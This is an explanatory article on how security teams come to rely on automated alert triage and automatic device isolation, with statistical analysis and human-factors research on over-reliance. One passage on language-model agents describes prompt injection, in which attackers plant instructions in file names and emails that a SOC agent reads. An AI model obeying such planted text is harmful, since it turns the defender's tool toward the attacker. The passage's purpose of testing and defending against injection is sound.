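# Trust in AI that runs security operations: how reliance on automated scanning and device isolation builds up, and how it fails

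## What security teams hand over to automation

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Its analysts work mostly from alerts, which detection tools send when activity may be an attack, such as a login from an unexpected country or a document that starts a program when opened. Many alerts concern an endpoint, meaning a laptop, server or other device on the network. Somebody has to decide whether each alert points to an attack, is harmless or needs more investigation. Analysts call this triage, and the conclusion is the verdict, usually malicious, benign or uncertain.

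SOCs now give much of this work to software. Automated scanning checks files, code, systems or alerts for threats or flaws without anyone asking each time. Some products also perform containment, which is any action that limits an attack, such as disabling an account or disconnecting a laptop from the network. A team relies on a tool when it acts on the tool's output without checking it, or lets the tool act. Trust is the belief that the tool will do its job in a given situation. An overworked analyst may rely on a tool without trusting it, accepting verdicts that they privately doubt. Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the tool performs on the task at hand. Over-reliance means relying on a tool where its performance does not justify it.

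The volume of alerts puts pressure on security teams to rely on automation. In the usual arrangement, described in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), Tier 1 analysts do the first triage, Tier 2 analysts investigate what Tier 1 passes up, and Tier 3 analysts hunt for attackers the tools have missed. Alerts pile up at Tier 1. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which SOC teams faced 4,484 alerts a day, or about one every 19 seconds, and ignored 67% of them.

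Specialist firms handle too much data for people to read it all. The threat-hunting service of the security company CrowdStrike analyses 7 trillion events a day across its customers' systems, according to the company's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026). Software narrows those to 14 million leads a day, and the service sends customers about 36,000 notifications a year, or roughly one for every 140,000 leads.

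Hardly any SOC has a careful person reading every alert, so that is the wrong baseline for judging automation. Ndichu and colleagues report that under sustained load, analysts suppress whole classes of alerts, skim by severity and rely too heavily on the severity scores that their tools assign. So some over-reliance existed before anyone installed an AI product.

### False alarms and rare attacks

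Most alerts are false alarms, but there is no settled figure for the proportion. Mohsin and colleagues quote 80%, 90% and 99% in different passages. To see what such a figure implies, suppose a tool screens 1,000 alerts, 10 of which come from real attacks.

| | Tool's verdict: malicious | Tool's verdict: benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 9 | 1 (false negative) | 10 |
| Harmless activity | 50 (false positives) | 940 | 990 |
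| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

A false positive is harmless activity that the tool labels an attack, and a false negative is an attack that it labels harmless. The base rate is the share of all cases that are real attacks, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of real attacks that the tool finds, here 9 of 10, or 90%. Precision is the share of its "malicious" verdicts that are correct, here 9 of 59, or about 15%. An analyst who opens the 59 flagged alerts will therefore find between five and six false alarms for every real attack. The tool is right about 949 of the 1,000 alerts, while a tool that called everything benign would be right about 990.

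Real base rates can be far lower than 1%. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large SOC in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. At that base rate, the tool in the table would be correct in about one of every 560 "malicious" verdicts, assuming the same recall and rate of false alarms on harmless activity. Axelsson described this base-rate problem for attack detection some two decades ago. A tool can be very good at telling attacks from harmless activity and still overwhelm its users with false alarms, because there is so much harmless activity.

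The table also shows why teams know more about the tool's precision than its recall. They learn its precision in their normal work, as they open the 59 flagged alerts. To measure recall, they would have to search the other 941 alerts for the one missed attack, which is the work they bought the tool to avoid.

### Four grades of delegation

A security team can hand more or less of its work to a tool, and each increase changes who can notice an error.

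In the lightest arrangement, the tool only gathers evidence. It fetches the account's recent logins, checks whether other machines have the same file, and shows the results beside the alert. Analysts still judge the alert themselves. They have a fair chance of spotting a wrong item if it conflicts with the other evidence, but they are much less likely to notice that the tool failed to fetch something.

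When the tool recommends a verdict, analysts see its conclusion along with the evidence and must confirm or overrule it. A person formally reviews every case, but the value of that review depends on the effort put into it. Analysts can agree with a click but have to investigate in order to disagree.

When a security team lets the tool close alerts, the ones it judges benign leave the queue without an analyst opening them. Analysts still catch false positives because they review the alerts judged malicious, but they don't see false negatives. The team discovers a false negative only if someone re-examines a sample of closed alerts, another alert points to the same attack, or the attack does visible damage.

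Mistakes are much easier to notice when a tool acts on devices and accounts than when it closes alerts. An employee whose laptop drops off the network in the middle of a call will ring the help desk, so the security team learns of the false positive, though only after it has done harm. Microsoft concedes that security teams might hesitate over automatic action because it can affect business operations. The hesitation is reasonable, but a team that requires approval for isolation while letting a tool close alerts unsupervised leaves the less noticeable mistakes unchecked.

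Mohsin and colleagues propose a more formal scale, with five levels of autonomy from 0 (analysts do everything) to 4 (the AI works alone), modelled on the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. They set autonomy *A* by a formula:

*A* = 1 − (λ₁*C* + λ₂*R*)(1 − *T*)

Here *C* is the complexity of the task, *R* its risk and *T* the analysts' trust, each between 0 and 1, and the two λs are weights. Trust rises with the tool's past performance and the quality of its explanations, and falls as uncertainty rises. For a task with *C* and *R* both at 0.8 and both weights at 0.5, trust of 0.5 gives an autonomy of 0.6, the top of Level 2. Raising trust to 0.9 gives an autonomy of 0.92, which is Level 4, though the task is just as risky. At complete trust, risk no longer affects the result. The formula is a proposal, illustrated with an AI assistant in a simulated SOC. It would be a flawed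 rule for real delegation because it substitutes trust for a limit on the damage an error could do.

The settings in commercial products do not exactly match any of these scales. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* lists five levels of automation for a group of devices: one full, three "semi" and one with no automated response. The strictest "semi" level requires approval for all remediation actions. However, according to Microsoft's configuration guide, attack disruption, the company's automatic containment feature, still runs without manual approval under the "semi" setting. An administrator who chose "semi" expecting a person to approve each containment would be mistaken. Only the setting with no automated response excludes the devices from attack disruption, and Microsoft recommends full automation.

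### Playbooks, statistical detection and agents

"AI" in a SOC can mean several technologies, and they go wrong in different ways.

The oldest kind of automation is the playbook, a fixed sequence of steps with conditions attached. Check Point's *Isolate potentially infected Microsoft Defender device (enforced by Endpoint)* describes a small playbook that isolates a device when Microsoft's Defender security software detects a high-severity infection on it. The administrator chooses how long the isolation lasts and whether it happens at once or waits for approval. Anybody can read such a playbook and predict what it will do, including its mistakes. It will miss attacks that its writer did not foresee, and it will respond the same way every time harmless activity matches its conditions.

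In statistical detection, a model learns from past data what attacks or ordinary behaviour looked like, and gives new activity a score. Someone must choose the score at which the tool raises an alert or takes action. A lower threshold finds more attacks but also raises more false alarms. The team has no written rule to inspect, so it judges the model by its results. Models that learn from labelled examples do well on familiar attacks but, in the studies that Mohsin and colleagues review, worse on new ones. They also need retraining as attacks change.

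The newest of these tools are agents built on language models. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. An agent lets such a model control other tools, so that it can run a search, read the result and choose its next step. It can investigate an alert that nobody wrote a rule for, then explain its reasoning in ordinary prose. This is convenient for the analyst, but a well-written explanation can accompany a wrong verdict. Ndichu and colleagues recommend testing these tools for hallucination, where the model invents facts, and for resistance to prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read. Prompt injection is a particular concern in a SOC because attackers wrote much of the text an agent reads there, from file names to emails.

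Products often combine the three. Microsoft's attack disruption uses graph models, decision trees, neural networks and small language models to detect whether an attack is under way. When it selects a device for isolation, it starts a playbook to isolate it. There is little research on how such systems behave in daily use. Only a small share of the 87 core studies in the survey by Ndichu and colleagues come from working SOCs.

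### How device isolation works

Device isolation cuts all of an endpoint's network connections except those needed to manage it. Analysts can isolate a device manually from the Defender console. In May 2026, Microsoft began a preview in which the software isolates devices automatically, according to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*.

The software first correlates signals from devices, accounts, email and cloud applications into one incident, because a single odd event seldom justifies cutting off somebody's computer. It then identifies which assets the attacker controls and compares the evidence with a confidence threshold, which Microsoft puts at 99% precision. If the evidence meets the threshold, the software selects an action. Blocking the account is often enough to stop an attacker who is moving between machines with a stolen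 account. If malicious code is already running on a laptop, isolating the laptop is the better choice, because blocking the account would leave the code running.

The laptop then loses all network traffic except its connection to the Defender service, which analysts use to monitor the device and later release it. The attacker can no longer send instructions to the malicious code, copy files out or reach other machines from the laptop. Full isolation allows no other exceptions, but Microsoft also offers selective isolation, in which administrators name processes, addresses or services that stay connected, such as a remote repair tool. Each exception helps the people fixing the machine but also gives the attacker slightly more opportunity to use the network.

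An analyst or a timer can release an isolated device. Analysts can select the device in the incident view and release it, as Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains, and the same console logs every automatic action. Microsoft's automatic isolation also ends by itself after a set period. Kaspersky's *Configuring the duration of automatic network isolation* gives a default of five hours for a rival product, after which the device can use the network without restriction. A timer limits the disruption from a false positive that nobody noticed, but it also restores an attacker's network access if the verdict was right and no analyst looked at the machine in time.

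Other limits restrict what the software can act on. Microsoft's automatic isolation covers only workstations that its software manages. For servers that the whole network depends on, such as those that check logins, Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* describes a measure that blocks only particular ports and directions of traffic and leaves the server running. Administrators can exclude user accounts, groups of devices and network addresses from automatic containment, although Microsoft advises against it. They have to open a support case to turn attack disruption off entirely.

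The console releases an isolated device through the one channel that isolation leaves open, the device's connection to the Defender service, and that connection can fail. Some office networks send all traffic through a web proxy or a virtual private network, and an isolated device on such a network may be unable to reach the service. Red Canary's *Defender for Endpoint Agent Stuck in Isolation* deals with this situation. Somebody has to take a script to the computer and run it there as an administrator. According to Microsoft, the script works only on that device, only on Windows, and only for three days.

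Isolation can cut off more machines than intended, or be undone by accident. Isolating a server that runs Microsoft's Hyper-V also cuts off every virtual machine it hosts. On Linux, an administrator who edits the firewall rules of an isolated device releases it, perhaps without meaning to. Similarly, Microsoft warns that if an organisation's own automation regularly checks that all active employees have working accounts, it may re-enable an account that attack disruption has just disabled.

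### The QNET case

Microsoft has published a second-by-second account of one automatic device isolation at QNET, a direct-selling company. Some time between 08:30 and 09:22, a user opened a malicious file. It started mshta.exe, a legitimate part of Windows that attackers often abuse, which fetched more code from an address the attacker controlled. That code ran at 09:23:20, and two detection engines raised alerts within the same second. Over the next 102 seconds, the software correlated the alerts and selected isolation as the response. The isolation playbook ran from 09:25:16 to 09:25:28. The device was isolated 128 seconds after the first detection, without any action by an analyst, and Microsoft observed no further malicious activity on it and no spread to other devices.

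Deciding took about four-fifths of the 128 seconds, and cutting the connection took 12. The cut would have taken just as long if a person had clicked the same button, so any time automation saved was in noticing the alerts and deciding what to do.

Microsoft, the vendor, chose to publish this success, and the evidence is weaker than the tone suggests. The 128 seconds are counted from the first detection, which came at least one minute and perhaps 53 minutes after the user opened the file. Malicious code ran on a connected machine for that whole time. Microsoft writes that a delay for human approval "could have been" the difference between a contained incident and stolen credentials. That is a fair guess, but one case with no comparison cannot show what a QNET analyst would have done, how quickly they would have acted, or how often the same software isolates the wrong machine.

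Microsoft's account of QNET illustrates how a team comes to organise itself around a tool. QNET has a small security operations centre, which Microsoft describes as relying on attack disruption for the first five minutes of a serious incident. Ben Bredenkamp, chief information officer of the parent group, says that staff now step in "knowing the situation is already under control". They were right in this incident, but an analyst who starts from that assumption has less reason to ask whether the attack was real or whether it reached a second machine.

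### The case for acting before a person has looked

The main argument for automatic containment is speed. An attacker who gets into one device usually wants to reach others, where the valuable data or the administrators' passwords are. Security companies use the term "breakout time" for the interval between first access and the first move to another system. CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes, and the fastest at 27 seconds. *How Faster Cyber-Attacks Are Reshaping Cybersecurity Strategy* (Palmer, 2026) gives CrowdStrike's earlier averages as 84 minutes in 2022, 62 in 2023 and 48 in 2024. ReliaQuest, another vendor, reports a similar average of 34 minutes for 2025 from its own cases, with the fastest intrusions at 4 minutes (*2026 annual cyber threat report*, 2026).

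Attackers' use of AI may shorten these times again. Microsoft's annual threat report, published in October 2026, found that AI let attackers find passwords, move between systems and copy out data in minutes instead of days (reported in Coker, 2026, *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*).

All these figures come from companies that sell automated defence, and the October report urges customers to invest in AI-based defences. However, Rapid7, which is in the same business, found in autumn 2026 that people still ran most of the attacks it tracked and that attackers had been slow to adopt AI agents. These findings weaken the more dramatic versions of the argument but have little effect on the basic one, because a human attacker with a stolen password and a few scripts can be quick enough.

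Twenty-nine minutes is plenty of time for an analyst to isolate a laptop if the analyst is looking at the right alert. In a SOC that gets an alert every 19 seconds and ignores two-thirds of them, the right alert may wait for hours. Automatic isolation saves time mostly by removing that wait, and much less by replacing slow human judgement. QNET's 128 seconds would comfortably beat the average attacker and ReliaQuest's fastest, but would be more than a minute and a half too slow for the 27-second intrusion.

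Isolating a laptop by mistake also does less lasting harm than failing to stop a data theft. An analyst can usually reverse the isolation with a click, and the employee loses some hours of work, but nobody can undo the theft. The difference is much smaller for a server that a hospital ward or a factory line depends on, which is presumably why Microsoft confines automatic isolation to workstations.

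Isolating devices does not, however, stop an attacker who never touches a company device. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Palmer that intruders are increasingly "logging in rather than hacking in", using stolen credentials to go straight to cloud services. CrowdStrike describes one criminal group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes this way. The useful response is to disable the account, but the evidence for doing so is harder to interpret because most of the attacker's activity looks like an employee's normal work.

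Speed is an argument for automatic containment, but it applies only loosely to closing alerts automatically. A delay in closing a harmless alert helps an attacker only if that alert keeps an analyst from a real one. The case for letting a tool close alerts rests on their volume, and it is only as strong as the tool's recall, which is the measure a busy SOC is least able to check.

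## Why a run of correct results builds reliance, and when it should

Teams rarely know a tool's recall, but they see its results every day and tend to check them less after a long run of correct ones. Researchers explained much of this decades ago while studying pilots, ship crews and industrial plant operators. Security analysts are in a similar position because a machine does most of the work and they are supposed to notice when it goes wrong.

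### How using a tool builds trust in it

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed research on trust between people and asked how far it applies to machines. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Reliance also depends on factors such as workload, the effort of using the tool, perceived risk and people's confidence in their own ability.

Trust and reliance reinforce each other. People learn about a tool mostly by watching it work, which usually requires using it. Good results raise their trust, so they check the tool less often and see fewer of its errors. Their trust can then keep growing even though the tool still makes occasional mistakes. Distrust can also sustain itself, because a team that distrusts a tool leaves it switched off and sees no results that might change its mind. According to Lee and See, a small difference in initial trust can therefore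 lead one person to automate everything and another to automate nothing.

Suppose a tool gives 500 verdicts a month and 2% of them are wrong. An analyst who checks all 500 in the first month finds about ten errors. A few months later, the analyst checks one verdict in ten and finds about one error. Once the analyst checks only one in fifty, most months turn up no errors at all. The tool's error rate hasn't changed, but the analyst remembers finding ten errors a month at first and now usually finds none.

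The loop is harder to escape with tools that take action. When a tool gathers information, people can compare its output with the raw data without relying on the tool. But a team has to let its software isolate devices to learn how well it does so, unless the product can show what it would have done.

Trust also lags behind performance. In experiments that Lee and See review, operators' trust fell after a fault and recovered gradually. A simple equation could describe this change, with the fault's effect largest at first and then fading. The same analysis accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in operators' reliance. This lag matters in security because vendors update their products often, and for some time after an update, analysts' trust still reflects the old version.

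Lee and See argue that trust should be calibrated, meaning that it matches the tool's performance. It should also have good resolution, so that a large change in the tool's ability produces a large change in trust. Finally, it should be specific to the function and the moment. An analyst who trusts a product because it catches infected attachments may extend that trust to its verdicts on cloud logins, where it has hardly any record.

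A new product has no local record, so early trust has to come from something other than past results. Lee and See distinguish three bases for trust: performance (what the tool has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). In one experiment, operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose trusted it highly from the start. A security team that has read the vendor's documentation is in much the same position. Nobody can inspect a statistical model rule by rule, so process adds little, and over time trust has to depend mostly on performance. Trust with a single basis tends to be fragile, which may be why a team's confidence in such a tool can collapse after one bad week.

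### Too much reliance and too little

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) calls over-reliance "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse". Lee and See give examples of both. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

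False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignore the base rate when they set an alarm's sensitivity. In the earlier example of 1,000 alerts, 50 of the 59 "malicious" verdicts were wrong. An analyst who works with that tool soon learns that a "malicious" verdict is usually wrong. The same analyst may still trust its "benign" verdicts completely, because those almost never cause trouble that anyone notices, so one person can both misuse and disuse the same tool.

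Researchers used to study two kinds of over-reliance separately. Complacency means monitoring a tool too little. Automation bias means accepting a tool's output instead of weighing the evidence, which leads people to follow wrong recommendations or miss what the tool did not flag. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) combines the two in a single model based on attention. Complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention, conditions much like those of Tier 1 work. Experience offers little protection, since experiments with seasoned pilots produced the same pattern.

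Checking less is not always complacent, though. Lee and See mention that operators may instead be weighing the time monitoring takes against the chance of a failure. If a check takes ten minutes and the tool is wrong in one of every 1,000 minor cases, an analyst who checks everything spends about 167 hours for each error found, which few managers would want. Whether someone checks too little depends on how often the tool errs and how much harm an error does, and analysts seldom know either.

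### The operator left with the hard cases

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines the work left to human operators in process plants and aircraft once machines do the routine work. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who has to monitor the system and take over when it fails. Both jobs become harder as the automation improves.

Taking over from automation requires skill, which fades without use. People recall knowledge easily only if they use it often, and they acquire this kind of knowledge by acting and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a worry that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. A SOC could have the same problem if software takes over Tier 1 triage, because future Tier 2 analysts learn to recognise attacks by doing that work.

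Taking over also requires knowing what is going on. Some manual operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who responds to a sudden alarm has had no time to do this. At QNET, the software isolated a laptop 128 seconds after the first detection, so an analyst asked to take over halfway through would have had about a minute to understand the incident.

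Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An analyst who clicks "approve" on a hundred isolation requests may similarly not notice what is in them. More fundamentally, if an organisation installed the software because it decides better and faster than a person, a person cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

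Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in operator training. A long run of correct results is therefore evidence that the tool is good, but also that the team is out of practice. The problem is probably milder in a SOC than in a smoothly running plant, because analysts still get a steady supply of other alerts, and Bainbridge accepts that frequent alarms keep operators in practice. Analysts are most at risk of losing the skills they need for the kinds of attack that the software handles from start to finish.

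### From one analyst's trust to a team's reliance

An analyst can lose trust in a tool in an afternoon, but an organisation that has arranged its work around the tool takes longer to stop relying on it. Organisations can become this dependent in several ways.

Reliance also comes partly from default settings. Microsoft recommends full automation, and an administrator who accepts that setting makes one decision that covers thousands of later isolations. After that, only exceptions take effort and need a justification.

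Staffing cuts make reliance on the tool hard to reverse. If a team of ten reviews every verdict and a year passes without a serious mistake, the manager may leave two vacancies unfilled and end the night shift. The team then relies on the tool at night whether or not anyone trusts it. If the tool fails, the manager can switch it off within minutes, but hiring and training replacement staff takes months.

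Performance targets can penalise analysts who still check automated verdicts. If a manager measures how many alerts each person handles in an hour, an analyst who reopens a "benign" verdict will look slower than a colleague who accepts it. Rechecking usually confirms the verdict, so it also looks pointless.

New analysts then learn the habit from written procedures, without having seen the tool's record. An analyst reads that alerts closed by the software need no action, and follows the instruction. Lee and See note that people often form their first view of a system from its reputation, gossip and formal roles. The new analyst's reliance comes from the organisation, and may last long after the conditions that justified it have changed.

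Parasuraman and Riley use the term "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how it will affect human performance. The operator is then left with whatever tasks the automation doesn't do, which encourages both misuse and disuse. The account here of defaults, staffing, targets and procedures is mostly an inference from this general theory, and its details may differ between SOCs.

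### What a clean record proves

Suppose a tool has isolated *n* devices and an investigation has confirmed that every isolation was correct. If the tool's true error rate is *e*, and errors occur independently, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record is the one that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

(1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05

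Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *e*) = −3.0, near enough. For small *e*, ln(1 − *e*) is close to −*e*, so

*e* ≈ 3/*n*

If a tool isolates 300 devices and none wrongly, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 1%, by the statistical rule of three. The true rate may be much lower, but the record is still consistent with one wrongful isolation in every hundred. Shorter runs are much weaker evidence. A tool that wrongly isolates one device in a hundred would still get through its first 50 isolations without an error about 60% of the time.

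A team can use the same equation to find how many cases it must check to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. For an error rate of 1%, *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1, so the team must check 299 cases. The last column below shows how long that would take a company that isolates two devices a week.

| True error rate | Checked cases needed | Time at two isolations a week |
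|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 15 weeks |
| 5% | 59 | 30 weeks |
| 1% | 299 | nearly 3 years |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | nearly 29 years |

A small company can find out fairly soon whether its tool is bad, but it will probably never confirm from its own record that the tool is excellent, because the vendor will have replaced the software many times before the company has collected enough results.

### Consistent errors, unseen misses and shared failures

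Even 300 clean results support the 1% bound only if somebody checked them, they are the right kind of result, and they are independent. Results from security tools often fail to meet each of these conditions.

A tool can be consistent and still be wrong. If a scanner examines the same file 100 times and returns "benign" every time, the team has learned that the verdict is repeatable, but it has only one test of whether the verdict is correct. People find this distinction hard to keep in mind. In experiments that Lee and See review, a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large, constant error did. That makes sense for a gauge that always reads five degrees too high, because the operator can subtract five. But if a scanner always misses one kind of malicious file, the team can't correct for the error until someone discovers it.

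A run of correct "malicious" verdicts helps estimate a tool's precision but not its recall. Two tools might each flag 100 devices in a year, 99 of them correctly, so both have 99% precision. If the first faced 100 real attacks and the second faced 1,000, the first missed one and the second missed 901. A team that checks only flagged devices cannot see this difference.

Closed alerts contain the missing evidence, but teams seldom recheck them. In the example of 1,000 alerts, the tool closed 941, including one real attack. An analyst rechecking random closed alerts from a large pool with the same miss rate would need to check about 2,800 for a 95% chance of finding a miss. At ten minutes each, that would take roughly 470 hours. If only 0.01% of alerts came from real attacks and the tool performed the same, the number would rise to about 284,000. Teams that sample closed alerts therefore need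 a better method than random selection. Bainbridge argued that automatic systems should fail obviously, but a tool that wrongly closes an alert gives almost no sign of the error.

Errors also come in groups. Suppose that 300 correct isolations came from ten outbreaks of 30 devices each, and that one detection rule fired throughout each outbreak. The verdicts within an outbreak would then be right or wrong together, so the team has only ten independent results, and the upper bound on the error rate is 26% instead of 1%. Future errors can also be linked when one update reaches every device. A large organisation with 10,000 isolations a year and a 1% error rate will have about 100 wrongful isolations. The help desk can handle two a week, but not all 100 on one Monday morning after a faulty update, even though the error rate for the year is the same.

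Attackers make past results an even less reliable guide to future ones. An attacker who finds a file that a scanner passes has good reason to use it again, whereas a machine part does not wear out faster because somebody noticed it was weak.

### Microsoft's 99% precision

Taken at face value, Microsoft's threshold of 99% precision for automatic isolation means that a company with 40 automatic isolations a year should expect a wrongful one about every two and a half years.

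The 99% figure is the software's precision, the share of its isolations that were correct. Microsoft's announcement does not give its recall, the share of attacker-controlled devices that it isolates. A vendor can usually raise precision by acting only on the clearest cases, but this lowers recall. Microsoft also does not explain how it decided which isolations were correct, or which period and customers the average covers. An organisation whose developers run unusual scripts all day could see much lower precision than a typical office.

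Customers would struggle to check the figure themselves. If the true precision were only 95%, the company with 40 isolations a year would still have a 13% chance of going a year without an error.

High average precision can also hide cases with weaker evidence. Suppose the evidence makes an attack 99.9% likely for 90 of 100 isolated devices and 91% likely for the other ten. Precision across all 100 is the advertised 99%, but the software has isolated ten devices on weaker evidence. A team deciding whether to let software isolate an important machine needs to know how weak the evidence for isolating that machine could be.

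### How sure is sure enough

How much certainty isolation requires depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that an attacker controls the device, *D* the cost of a wrongful isolation and *L* the loss that isolation averts if the attack is real. Isolating the device has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*D*, because it does harm when there was no attack. Leaving it connected has an expected cost of *pL*. Isolation is the better choice when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*D*, which rearranges to

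*p* > *D*/(*D* + *L*)

The figures below are invented, but they show how far the answer can move.

| | Cost of wrongful isolation (*D*) | Loss averted (*L*) | Isolate if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | $500 | $50,000 | about 1% |
| Payment server | $200,000 | $500,000 | about 29% |

*L* has to be the loss that isolation averts compared with what would otherwise happen. The table's thresholds apply only if nobody else would stop the attack. If an analyst could look at the device soon enough to prevent 90% of the loss, isolating it at once averts only the remaining 10%, and the threshold rises to about 9% for the laptop and 80% for the payment server. It might therefore be right to isolate the server automatically at night, when no analyst is likely to be available, but to make a phone call instead during the day.

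Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use the same formula to decide when an analyst should investigate an alert further. If a missed attack is counted as ten times as bad as a false alarm, the analyst should investigate when the probability of an attack is above 1/11, or about 9%. They warn that a model's confidence score is often not a true probability. Alerts with a score of 0.9 might turn out to be attacks only 60% of the time, so putting 0.9 into the formula would give the wrong answer. To correct this, they adjust the scores to match how often such alerts really were attacks.

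A simulation on a standard set of network data compared this approach with an imagined analyst who escalates only alerts with a raw score of at least 0.7. The adjusted scores and lower threshold cut the total penalty for errors by orders of magnitude. However, no analysts took part, and a low threshold is bound to do well when one miss counts as much as ten false alarms. The warning about scores is more useful than the size of the improvement.

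Microsoft's threshold is far more cautious than the formula, which taken literally would have a company isolate a laptop on a 1% suspicion. The caution is reasonable because in practice *D* grows with the number of mistakes. If 99 of every 100 isolations interrupted someone's ordinary work, the help desk would be overwhelmed and managers would soon demand that the feature be turned off. Microsoft probably has a commercial reason for caution too, since customers always notice a wrongful isolation but seldom learn about an attack the software missed.

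The thresholds also determine how long a clean record a team needs, and for isolation it can be short. After *n* correct isolations and no wrongful ones, the 95% lower bound on precision is 0.05 to the power 1/*n*. Two correct isolations put it at 22%, already above both thresholds for the laptop, so a team does not need 300 clean results before it lets software isolate laptops. Even for the payment server with an analyst on hand, 14 are enough. This holds only if the next cases resemble the earlier ones, and a good record on laptops is weak evidence about servers.

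Closing an alert unread makes sense only if the expected loss, *pL* (the probability that the alert is an attack times the loss from missing one), is below the cost of reading it. If reading an alert costs $20 and a missed attack costs $50,000, this holds only if fewer than one in 2,500 closed alerts is an attack. To show this with 95% confidence, a team would have to recheck about 7,500 closed alerts and find no misses. If a missed attack costs $500,000, the team would have to recheck about 75,000.

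These numbers are sensitive to the assumptions. At a base rate of 0.01%, using the $50,000 figure, the average alert would be safe enough to close unread before any tool had looked at it. But the contrast with isolation is large enough to hold despite considerable error in the inputs. Teams tend to investigate each isolated device, even though a short record would be enough there, and hardly ever reopen closed alerts, where they need a very long one.

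### Whether more human review helps

If a clean record proves so little about misses, the obvious remedy is to have people review more of the tool's verdicts. A mathematical model from September 2026 suggests that this can backfire. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, imagine three detection tools, which between them flag 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of harmless activity. Analysts review a share *r* of the alerts, chosen at random. They confirm 90% of the real attacks they see and wrongly confirm 5% of the false alarms. The system acts by itself on everything they don't review. This gives

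detection = 0.984 × (0.9*r* + 1 − *r*)

false alarms = 0.143 × (0.05*r* + 1 − *r*)

As the share under review rises from 12% to 100%, the false-alarm rate falls from 0.126 to 0.007, but detection also falls, from 0.971 to 0.885.

Detection falls as review increases because the model assumes that the system acts on every unreviewed alert and always succeeds. Review therefore can't stop any attack that the software would have let through, and it lowers detection whenever an analyst dismisses a real attack by mistake. If automatic action worked for only 80% of the unreviewed attacks, detection would be about 80% with minimal review and would rise to 88.5% with full review. In a SOC where nobody acts on unreviewed alerts, which is closer to what overloaded teams report, reviewing 12% of alerts would stop only about 11% of attacks. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that less reliable automation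 would shift the balance back towards human review. All the inputs are illustrative, and the model also assumes that the three tools miss attacks independently.

Even if the model's assumptions hold, the right amount of review depends on how much harm each kind of error does. At the model's 2% base rate, 10,000 events would include 200 attacks. Full review would stop about 17 fewer of these than minimal review, but it would avoid about 1,170 wrongful actions, or about 68 for each additional attack let through. With the invented figures above, stopping an attack on a laptop is worth 100 wrongful isolations, so minimal review is better. Stopping one on the payment server is worth only two and a half, so full review is much better there.

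Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that it is best to review some alerts but not all of them. Their equations do not support this. Detection and false alarms both change linearly with *r*, so if each error and each review carries a fixed penalty, the best choice is nearly always to review every alert or none. Reviewing only some would make sense if analysts started with the alerts the software was least certain about, because each further review would then help less than the one before.

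## Experiments on how analysts respond to AI verdicts

A busy SOC seldom learns which of its tool's verdicts were wrong. Researchers who study over-reliance therefore give people a tool, decide in advance when it will fail, and count how many of the failures people catch.

### Steady software and missed failures

The classic experiment on complacency comes from aviation research. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people complete four 30-minute sessions of a simple flight simulation. Participants kept a target centred with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks by hand, while software monitored the gauges for malfunctions. The software missed some malfunctions, which participants had to catch themselves.

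Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describe more fully what appears to be the first of the paper's two experiments. It had 24 participants, and sixteen malfunctions occurred at unpredictable moments in every ten-minute block. When the software caught a malfunction, a red light came on and the software corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had drifted off centre and press the right key.

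For some participants, the software caught the same number of malfunctions in every block, either 14 of 16 (87.5%) or 9 of 16 (56.25%). For the others, its recall alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The experimenters told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but warned them that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it.

The groups did not differ significantly in the first block. In every later block, people with the erratic software caught significantly more of its failures. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate for people with steady software stayed low. The experimenters shut the software off for the last 20 minutes. The people who had worked with steady software then improved but never reached the other group's level.

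Both groups did equally well with the joystick and the fuel, so the erratic group had not neglected those tasks to watch the gauges. The 1993 paper also reports that when watching the gauges was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability varied. This supports the view that complacency comes from tasks competing for attention.

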